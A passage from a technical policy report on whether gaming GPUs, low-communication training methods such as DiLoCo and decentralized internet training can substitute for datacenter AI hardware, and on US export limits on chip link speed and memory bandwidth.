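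IAPS thought Chinese demand for gaming cards would depend mainly on the supply of Chinese AI chips, which it expected to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. But Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches roughly 750 to 800 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than three times as fast as the RTX 5090. Epoch AI still expects China to remain behind NVIDIA in chip performance and volume for the rest of the decade, even if Huawei keeps to its schedule and Chinese memory makers expand as planned. Gaming cards could therefore remain attractive to Chinese buyers who can't get enough accelerators.

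Jon Peddie Research reports that Beijing itself has blocked the RTX 5090 D v2, a version for the Chinese market with 24 GB of memory and a firmware limit on its AI speed. None of the scenarios covers this restriction. Chinese customers can still buy the RTX 5080, but it has only 16 GB, so it would take 70 of them just to fit the training of a 70-billion-parameter model in memory.

### Training runs on gaming cards

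*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group based at Tsinghua University trained a 2-billion-parameter language model from scratch on RTX 5090s. They used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 for the next 960 billion. Each server had eight cards sharing a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection. That gave each card 50 Gb/s, an eighth of what an H100 usually gets.

On 24 cards, each card did a median of 238 teraFLOP/s of useful work, about 73% of its peak for the run's mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On 96 cards, the median fell to 192 teraFLOP/s, or 59%, partly because exchanging gradients took up a larger share of each step. These speeds depended on modified drivers that NVIDIA doesn't support. With standard drivers, the cards would exchange data more slowly.

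The run took 17.6 days, and the model's average score on 15 tests came close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 Alibaba model. Luo and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $6,900, not counting failed runs, networking, storage or staff. They assumed $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $4.00 for an H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. At those prices, the gaming card does 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, slightly below IAPS's range of three to six times. The comparison favours the gaming card, because $0.31 is the group's own cost for hardware and electricity spread over five years, while $4.00 is a commercial rental price.

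This run put little load on the network because the model was small and the batch was large. Each of the 96 cards processed about 65,500 tokens between gradient exchanges, compared with about 1,000 per GPU in the earlier 4,096-GPU example. Luo and colleagues combined data and pipeline parallelism and avoided tensor parallelism.

A 70-billion-parameter model would be harder to train this way. A batch of 4 million tokens contains about 1,000 passages of 4,096 tokens, so if each card works on a whole passage, only about 1,000 cards can be busy at once. To use more, a developer has to split the work on each passage among several cards, usually by tensor parallelism. Luo and colleagues measured about 27 GB/s per card when all eight cards in a server combined their results, less than half of what the PCI Express slot can carry one way. At that speed, eight-way tensor parallelism would take 336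 microseconds per token to exchange data and 251 to do the arithmetic, so the cards could reach at most 43% of their peak speed.

Developers can also divide each passage among several cards, which usually requires much less traffic between cards than tensor parallelism. The Puro-2B run didn't test this, and each card would still need enough memory for its part of the model.

In older fine-tuning tests, the speed gap between datacenter and gaming cards depended heavily on the method. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared servers with RTX 4090s to servers with A800s, the version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China. Both trained a small set of parameters added to a 7-billion-parameter model. The A800s were about five times as fast with the basic method, and nearly 13 times as fast when the software also sharded the weights with ZeRO's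 stage 3. An A800 has only about 1.9 times the arithmetic throughput of an RTX 4090, so links, memory and software must account for most of the difference.

Newer software lets a single server work with much larger models. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports full training of models with up to 32 billion parameters on eight RTX 4090s, and fine-tuning of a 235-billion-parameter model. The cards have only 192 GB of memory between them, but the server has 800 GB of main memory. The tests measured speed over ten steps and didn't include a full pretraining run. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take that server about three years at peak speed, or nearly four if it recomputed activations as it did in the tests.

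### Matching 1,000 accelerators

The table shows the estimated number of RTX 5090s needed to match 1,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic. The middle column assumes both chips use the same share of their peak throughput. The last column assumes the gaming cards use half as large a share, such as 20% when the B200s reach 40%. This assumed loss is roughly in line with the estimate for tensor parallelism above.

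| | 1,000 B200s | RTX 5090s, equal efficiency | RTX 5090s, half the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 10,740 | 21,480 |
| Servers with eight chips | 125 | 1,343 | 2,685 |
| Power for the chips alone, megawatts | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Network ports | 1,000 at 400 Gb/s | 2,686 at 200 Gb/s | 5,370 at 200 Gb/s |
| Total memory, terabytes | 180 | 344 | 687 |

The power figures use 1,000 watts for a B200 and 575 for an RTX 5090. The gaming cards have two 200 Gb/s ports per server, as in the Tsinghua cluster. Even in the middle column, they have about a third more total network bandwidth than the B200s and nearly twice as much memory. But they divide both among almost 11 times as many chips and have no NVLink to join those chips into larger units.

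Giving every card its own port would take 10,740 ports in the middle column and 21,480 in the last column. NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer had one 200 Gb/s port for each A100, plus two more per server for storage, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). Selene needed 850 switches for 560 servers. On a 530-billion-parameter model, its A100s reached 36% to 40% of their peak speed.

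Electricity adds less to the cost than you would expect from the sixfold difference in power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 5.2 megawatts in the middle column would cost about $3.6 million a year, and the extra 11.4 megawatts in the last column about $8 million, excluding cooling. The loss of efficiency matters more. At the prices Luo and colleagues used, it would reduce the gaming card's advantage over the H200 from 2.7 to about 1.4 times as much work per dollar, and a cheaper H200 contract could eliminate the remaining advantage.

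Matching 1,000 Rubin accelerators would take about 19,100 RTX 5090s and 11 megawatts even at equal efficiency.

A stockpile of the size IAPS described could do the arithmetic for a large training run within months. At 20% of their peak speed, 100,000 RTX 5090s would need about eight weeks to do the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP commonly thought to have gone into training GPT-4. A million cards could do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about four and a half months, drawing 575 megawatts for the cards alone.

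A million cards probably could not sustain even 20% of their peak while training one model. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. Split across a million cards, a batch that size would give each card 63 tokens per step, about a thousandth of what each card processed in the Puro-2B run. A stockpile would be more useful for many smaller training runs, or for generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, because the cards could work in separate groups.

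### Reliability, staffing and used cards

Large clusters of gaming cards would also be harder to keep running. Gaming cards generally have weaker protection against memory errors than accelerators, which detect and correct most of them, so an error is more likely to go unnoticed and corrupt a result. The Puro-2B run finished successfully, but it used only about 22,500 card-hours. A cluster of 21,480 cards would use that many in just over an hour, so a fault too rare to appear in that run could still occur several times a day.

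The extra servers would also need more staff. If servers fail equally often, a cluster with 2,685 of them would have about 21 times as many failures as one with 125. In a conventional training run, one failed server can stop all the others until staff replace it or restart the run without it. Gaming cards also have bulky coolers designed for desktop cases, which often have to be changed to fit the cards into dense servers.

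IAPS judged the problems with drivers, form factor and warranty support manageable with substantial engineering effort. The Tsinghua group's work supports this for a cluster of 96 cards. The closest precedent for tens of thousands of cards is DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster, which ran about 10,000 chips without full NVLink, but those were A100s with HBM.

Used cards might lower the cost. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) says that hundreds of thousands of cards made for cryptocurrency mining face obsolescence, and examines whether they could ease AI chip shortages. The card it tested, NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, has only 8 GB of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter training run would need 140 of them just to fit in memory. Used gaming cards can also be expensive. According to reports relayed by TechRadar, some Chinese datacenters have used gaming cards for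 AI and later resold them for about $2,700 to $5,500 each, more than the $1,999 launch price of a new NVIDIA RTX 5090.

Better software could help more than cheaper cards, although some improvements help accelerators just as much. 8-bit arithmetic made the Puro-2B training run 36% faster with little loss of quality, but accelerators since the H100 support 8-bit training too. To narrow the gap, software has to make up for what gaming cards lack, either by moving data into the server's main memory, as RoundPipe's tests did, or by reducing how much data the cards exchange.

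## Training methods that need little communication

Low-communication training can cut traffic between nodes in a pretraining run by a factor of several thousand, and developers have used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. But each node in that run was a server with at least eight accelerators. The main run that relied on consumer cards did about as much useful work per second as 26 H100s. Premise 3, that software won't remove the need for datacenter hardware, therefore still holds for large-scale pretraining on consumer devices. It is much weaker for the network between sites and for reinforcement learning.

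Without methods that reduce communication, training large models over home connections would be impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train using ordinary data parallelism and 60 Mb/s uploads.

### DiLoCo

Most low-communication methods build on DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each node has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. A round of training goes as follows:

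1. Every node starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Node m trains alone for H steps, called inner steps, usually with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. It ends with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. The node calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M nodes average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update θ. All nodes start the next round from the result.

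The outer optimizer keeps a running total of past differences, v, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up:

v ← 0.9v + Δ, then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v).

DiLoCo's usual settings are 0.9 and 0.7. Simply averaging the nodes' parameters would give θ − Δ. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google, reports that Douillard and colleagues found that the version with momentum produced much better models.

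Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H inner steps. Douillard and colleagues used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts total traffic by up to 500-fold.

DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory that each node needs. At 16 bytes per parameter, a single RTX 5090 could hold the training state of a model with at most 2 billion parameters, not counting activations. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of nearly 30 GB when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a DiLoCo variant, which is almost all the memory on that card. For a larger model, each node has to be a group of chips with fast links among them. Eight gaming cards in one server could hold the training state of a model with up to 16 billion parameters, also without activations, so DiLoCo could join several small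 clusters of gaming cards into a larger run.

### Smaller updates and shorter waits

Quantization stores each number in an update with fewer bits. Sending 8 bits instead of 32 cuts traffic fourfold, and sending 4 bits cuts it eightfold. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest ones. Both lose information, so many methods use error feedback, in which each node records what it left out and adds it to its next update. Small changes that keep recurring add up this way and eventually become large enough to send.

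SparseLoCo combines all of these techniques with DiLoCo's inner steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the settings they used for their 72-billion-parameter model. The software divides the update into chunks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each. It sends 2 bits for each value kept and 12 bits for its position, so the average is

(64/4,096) × 14 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

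Each update is 146 times smaller than it would be if every value were sent at 32 bits. The nodes also exchange updates only every 30 steps, so each node uploads about 4,400 times less data than if it sent full 32-bit gradients at every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, an update is about 2 GB, which takes 4.4 minutes to upload at 60 Mb/s.

Downloads are larger because every node fetches the updates of all the others. With 20 nodes, each downloads about 37 GB per round, which takes 10 minutes at 500 Mb/s. A server with eight B200s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 12 minutes for the 30 inner steps. With 1,000 nodes, the download would grow to about 2 terabytes and take almost nine hours. Scaling to thousands of nodes would therefore require another way to combine the updates.

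The same settings would cut the upload time for a DeepSeek-V3-sized model from millennia to about seven months, which is manageable. But each participant would still need 10.7 terabytes of memory, as much as 336 RTX 5090s have.

DiLoCo nodes also sit idle while they exchange updates. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the model's parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. This avoids one large burst of traffic and lets a node keep training while a fragment is in transit. According to Epoch AI, streaming, infrequent exchanges and 4-bit values together reduce the strain on bandwidth 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

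The drawback is that a fragment is slightly out of date by the time it arrives. In tests of Streaming DiLoCo, delays of up to five steps caused a negligible loss of quality, but longer delays make training less effective. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this, in which each node alternates between two sets of parameters, training from one while the update calculated from the other travels over the network. This method reached a lower loss than other versions of DiLoCo that carry out the whole exchange while computing continues, but the tests covered only models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and at most 16 nodes.

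### The cost in model quality

When nodes train separately, their parameters diverge, and averaging them doesn't fully correct for this. Charles and colleagues (2025) measured how DiLoCo's performance changes with the number of nodes. Epoch AI interprets their results to mean that training the same model on eight nodes instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute. Assuming that every further eightfold increase in nodes also multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much as one.

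A million gaming cards, in groups of 96 like the Tsinghua cluster described earlier, would form about 10,400 nodes. Low-communication training might let them work on one model, but that extrapolation, which goes far beyond the data, suggests that about five-sixths of their arithmetic would go to making up for lost efficiency.

Koneputugodage and colleagues tested the trade-off at consumer connection speeds. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, each acting as a separate node, and simulated the share of time the chips would spend computing at different network speeds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

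| Method | Steps between exchanges | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens | Time spent computing at 100 Mb/s | Time spent computing at 200 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 17.53 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 18.65 | 36% | 53% |
| DiLoCo | 500 | 22.67 | 74% | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% | 92% |
| Factored Gossip, background averaging only | 100 | 19.42 | 56% | 100% |
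| Factored Gossip, with exchanges between pairs | 100 | 18.80 | 36% | 66% |

Factored Gossip DiLoCo lets each node continue from its own latest parameters while the average of all nodes' parameters arrives in the background. Nodes can also pause to swap updates with one randomly chosen partner, which keeps their parameters closer together but reduces the time they spend computing. Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens at 200 Mb/s would take 16 weeks with background averaging only, compared with 29 weeks for DiLoCo. They didn't compress the updates, so adding quantization or sparsification could shorten the waits further.

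The losses with 500 and 1,000 steps between exchanges look much worse than Douillard and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the runs were short. Ten billion tokens took about 19,000 training steps, so nodes that trained alone for 1,000 steps at a time combined their work only 19 times. With 100 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo's perplexity was 6.4% higher than ordinary training's after 10 billion tokens and 4.5% higher after 30 billion. Doubling the number of nodes to 16, with the same total batch, widened the gap at 10 billion tokens to 16%.

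The Google paper reports more favourable results for its method, Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets groups of chips work at their own pace while a central program combines whatever updates are ready. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes one at every step. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters also came close to conventionally trained models of the same size.

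Decoupled DiLoCo also loses less training time to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. The chips spent 88% of their time on useful work with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 58% with data parallelism that can continue without the failed chips. This resilience gives large developers a reason to adopt the method even when they have plenty of bandwidth.

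These results don't necessarily contradict the 1.5-fold penalty in training compute from Charles and colleagues, because a difference of that size can change benchmark scores by less than the normal variation between runs. The Google experiments also used accelerators in datacenters and synchronized each fragment every 24 steps, so they provide little evidence about nodes that train for hundreds of steps between synchronizations over home connections.

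### Splitting a model across slow links

A home computer can take part in training a large model only if it holds just some of the layers, as in pipeline parallelism. In SWARM, a pipeline method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, several computers hold copies of each group of layers. Software sends each microbatch through whichever computers are available, so a slow or failed one doesn't stop the run. Long (2024) reports in *Decentralized Training Looms* that SWARM trained a GPT-style model of about 1.3 billion parameters over 200 Mb/s connections, with roughly a twofold slowdown. Long founded Pluralis Research, a company that develops such methods.

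Larger models suit pipelines better because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between them but quadruples the arithmetic inside each layer. Even so, home connections are too slow for an ordinary pipeline. A 70-billion-parameter model would need a chain of at least 35 RTX 5090s. Each card would hold only 2 billion parameters, so it could process about 7,000 tokens per second at 40% of its peak speed. But a card in the middle of the chain has to send 33 KB per token, so a 60 Mb/s upload would limit it to 229 tokens per second.

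Pluralis' Protocol Models reduce this traffic up to 100-fold. In an ordinary model of width d, each token passes between layers as a list of d numbers. Protocol Models restrict what each layer may add to the list, so that all the additions fit a shared pattern and can be described by only k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. The sender transmits those k numbers, and the receiver reconstructs the full list from them and the token's original values, which it can look up for itself. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form.

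With 100-fold compression, the same upload could carry about 23,000 tokens per second, more than the gaming card can process. But a microbatch has to cross 34 connections in each direction, so the cards need many microbatches in progress to stay busy, and each takes up memory. Cards that hold copies of the same layers also have to synchronize their parameters. For 2 billion parameters, an ordinary exchange at 16 bits would take about 18 minutes, so the run would still need infrequent or partial synchronization.

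Restricting the layers also makes the model worse. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of compression with SparseLoCo in a 512-million-parameter model. Eightfold compression raised perplexity from 15.4 to 17.1, or to 16.7 after they adjusted the training settings. Loss was 3.8% higher with eightfold compression than without compression, and 8.1% higher with 100-fold compression. Performance fell slightly less when only half of the model's copies used compressed links.

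Obeidi and colleagues simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model divided into four parts, over links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. They found that eightfold compression could keep chips busy more than 97% of the time. However, each part would need about 280 GB of memory, so participants would still need servers rather than home computers.

BlockTrain, from the company Spheroid Labs, avoids sending activations between computers during training. Each computer trains one block of layers to predict the correct text from a distorted version of it, with a different amount of distortion for each block. The software then runs the blocks in sequence to produce text. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports a loss of 1.359 on text processed one byte at a time, compared with about 1.32 for a conventionally trained model.

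BlockTrain's result came from a 12-layer model, far too small to show whether separately trained blocks can match a large language model. In a simulated wide-area network, its loss stayed close to that of fully synchronized training when 86% of participants' updates arrived in time, but was clearly higher when only 61% did.

### Pretraining runs over the internet

The table lists four of the main pretraining runs. Training FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

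| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14, with 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved participants, probably with accelerator servers |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards |

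Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools computing power from different owners, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. The nodes ran 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit values. According to Epoch AI, they computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, so they spent 84% of the time computing. If each node exchanged about 20 GB in those 7 minutes, as a standard all-reduce would require, its connection averaged about 380 Mb/s.

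Nous Research, another start-up, trained Consilience with its own optimizer, DeMo, which exchanges a small part of the update at every step instead of waiting many steps between exchanges. Training a 40-billion-parameter model like Consilience takes about 640 GB of memory, the total on eight H100s. If each node held a full copy, a home computer could not have taken part.

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were weak models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and the Consilience version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that such projects mainly aimed to show that global training runs were possible rather than to make the best model, so the scores may understate what the methods can do.

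Covenant-72B is much stronger. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster. But it trailed both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6% to their 84.3% and 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and training data has improved since then.

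The 20-node maximum comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo. Twenty nodes with eight B200s each have 160 accelerators, with as much arithmetic throughput as about 1,700 RTX 5090s. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, and a system built on the Bittensor blockchain checked whether each participant's updates improved the model and paid them accordingly. Fewer participants joined than the developers had hoped, so they extended the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

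The 72-billion-parameter run shows that developers can train at this scale without a fast network between servers. Each server still had HBM and NVLink, so the run is not evidence that developers can do without them.

Pluralis-8B is a more direct test of consumer hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven pipeline stages, compressed the traffic between stages about 100-fold, and averaged a small part of the parameters in the background. Over 40 days, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's training loss stayed close to that of a version trained in a datacenter. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in an averaging round.

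The pool processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for each teraFLOP of its computing power, which implies a total of only about 40 petaFLOP/s. That equals the peak 16-bit throughput of 41 H100s or 193 RTX 5090s. Avraham and colleagues put the pool's efficiency at 63% of an H100 cluster's, so about 26 H100s in a datacenter, which would fit in four servers, could have done the same work.

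The efficiency figure is still impressive, given that the contributors used home connections and their number kept changing. If a much larger pool could maintain it, consumer cards would be a serious alternative for medium-sized models. At 40% of peak, 3,500 RTX 5090s in 100 chains of 35 could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 23 days. No public run has tested chains that long. With a larger model, each card would hold a smaller share of the layers, and each token would pass through more home connections.

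Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than pretraining. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compressing both pipeline traffic and gradient exchanges made adaptation more than 40 times faster over slow links, without making the models worse. Compressing only the pipeline traffic made it up to nine times faster. A group with consumer cards could therefore adapt a strong open model, but someone else would have to pretrain it.

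### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining because most of the computers don't need to exchange gradients. They download the model, generate attempts at a task, and send the results to a smaller group of servers that do the training. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB at 4 bytes per token, which a 60 Mb/s connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds.

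The download is much larger. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB and takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 Mb/s. If every computer had to use the latest version, most would sit idle after each update. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting them generate attempts with an older version, often two to five updates old, while the new one downloads.

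Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run as of the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts. The software discarded groups of attempts that all earned the same score, because the model could learn nothing from them. The generating nodes therefore had to produce more attempts for each training step, and they used four times as much computing power as the training nodes.

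Gaming cards are better suited to text generation than to pretraining because generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A 32-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits takes up about 17 GB, which fits on one RTX 5090. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters don't fit on one card, so the advantage shrinks as models grow.

Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, although they say the cause could be a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the decentralized method. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralized setting.

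### Whether volunteers can gather enough chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that internet training at frontier scale was probably feasible, but that decentralized projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. It based its view of the technical feasibility on INTELLECT-1 having used few of the available methods. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large and about 64 times as much training compute. Streaming synchronization would allow a model twice as large again, with four times the compute.

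Those steps would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used. Reaching the frontier therefore depends on whether stronger compression, such as Covenant-72B's 0.22 bits per parameter, still works on much larger models. But Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

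Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. Decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks can keep growing that fast, and compares them with earlier projects that pooled computers:

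- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money could build an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- All the world's AI chips together equalled about 15.7 million H100s, while the largest datacenters held about 300,000 each. Many of those chips may sit idle at times, but a decentralized project could use only a fraction of them.

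Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. But if they grew 20-fold a year, they would reach those limits in about one to three years. Folding@home's total may also overstate how large training runs could get, since AI training is a very different workload from protein simulation, as Kryś and colleagues caution.

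Recent runs haven't kept up with the trend. A 20-fold increase over the largest runs of 2025 would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B used even less.

Long argues that paying participants could attract far more computing power than any single company owns. His main example is also Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. That figure makes the network look much larger than Epoch AI's one-gigawatt comparison does, because AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining equipment, which can't train models. In its scenario for joining 23 datacenters, Epoch AI put the cost of buildings and racks at about $24 billion per gigawatt, so Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy only 1.25 gigawatts of AI capacity.

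A training network also has to offer participants something in return. Bitcoin miners earn coins as they work, but a model has no commercial value until it is good enough for people to pay for it. Covenant-72B paid its participants through a blockchain. Pluralis plans to prevent any one participant from obtaining all the parameters, so that the contributors can charge for the finished model. By mid-2025, the main start-ups in the field had together raised about $145 million, according to Kryś and colleagues. That would buy about 4,500 H100s at about $32,000 each.

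### Joined datacenters and public volunteers

Kryś and colleagues recommend separate names for two arrangements that are both sometimes called "decentralized." In distributed training, one organization coordinates several datacenters in different places. In decentralized training, members of the public or separate organizations contribute hardware without a central coordinator. Even the public runs are only partly decentralized by this definition. Pluralis, for example, uses its own software to control who may join its run and which part of the model each participant receives.

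Large AI companies already use distributed training. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and Epoch AI describes a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 km apart. These companies distribute training mainly to use electricity from several places. They can afford dedicated fibre, so they may not need to accept the quality loss that comes with infrequent exchanges. Inside each datacenter, they still use HBM, scale-up links and cluster networks.

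Governments could track distributed training much more easily in datacenters than among volunteers with gaming cards. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. So far, though, volunteers have trained much smaller models.

Better methods won't necessarily help volunteers catch up, because large companies can adopt them too. Kryś and colleagues note that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need, and expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. They suggest the controls could focus on memory bandwidth and on networking equipment inside each node. A DiLoCo node that trains a large model still needs fast links among its own chips, even if it rarely communicates with other nodes.

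## Export limits on a chip's link speed and memory bandwidth

The United States has tried to restrict exports of whole chips based on their link speed and memory bandwidth. Regulators could define and measure both, consistent with premise 4. But NVIDIA kept designing chips that stayed just under the limits and gave up as little useful performance as possible. The original rule made this easy because it covered only chips that reached both of two limits, so NVIDIA just had to keep a chip below one of them.

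### The 600 GB/s limit of October 2022

US controls on AI chips began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had both an arithmetic throughput of at least 4,800 (in the units now called TPP) and links that carried at least 600 GB/s. The link figure counted both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs.

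The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the wording of the link limit. The limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the threshold speed, so a seller couldn't avoid it by slowing a fast chip with a software setting. It excluded connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM and GDDR, so it didn't restrict memory bandwidth.

Both limits closely matched NVIDIA's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink. About a month after the rule, NVIDIA announced the A800, a version of the A100 for China with slower links. The H800, based on the H100, followed in 2023. The table compares these chips with the H20 and the H200, which became important later.

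| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | NVLink, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,830 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | 900 |

The H800 kept the H100's full AI arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Its TPP was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its links carried only about 528 GB/s, including 128 GB/s of PCI Express. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank review of the controls, gives the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s. The table instead uses the NVLink figure of 400 GB/s reported by DeepSeek, which trained its models on the chip.

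### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a skilled developer could do with the slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. In each direction, NVLink carried about 160 GB/s in practice and each chip's InfiniBand card about 40 GB/s. NVLink was therefore about four times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with nine times on an H100 based on advertised speeds.

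DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model split among eight H100s, each token needed 53 microseconds of arithmetic and 20 microseconds of exchanges between chips. At the H800's advertised 200 GB/s, the exchanges would take 46 microseconds. DeepSeek instead used 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips. It could train without tensor parallelism partly because its software saved memory in other ways, such as by recomputing some activations.

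Expert parallelism also needs a lot of communication. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A typical layer has 256 experts, divided among eight servers, and sends each token to eight experts. If those eight experts were all on different servers, the token's values would have to cross the network eight times.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. The model scores how well each expert suits a token, and the software picks the servers whose best experts have the highest combined scores. It then sends one copy of the token's values to each chosen server over InfiniBand, and NVLink carries them to the chips that hold the selected experts. This halves the maximum network traffic, but a token sometimes can't use one of its highest-scoring experts.

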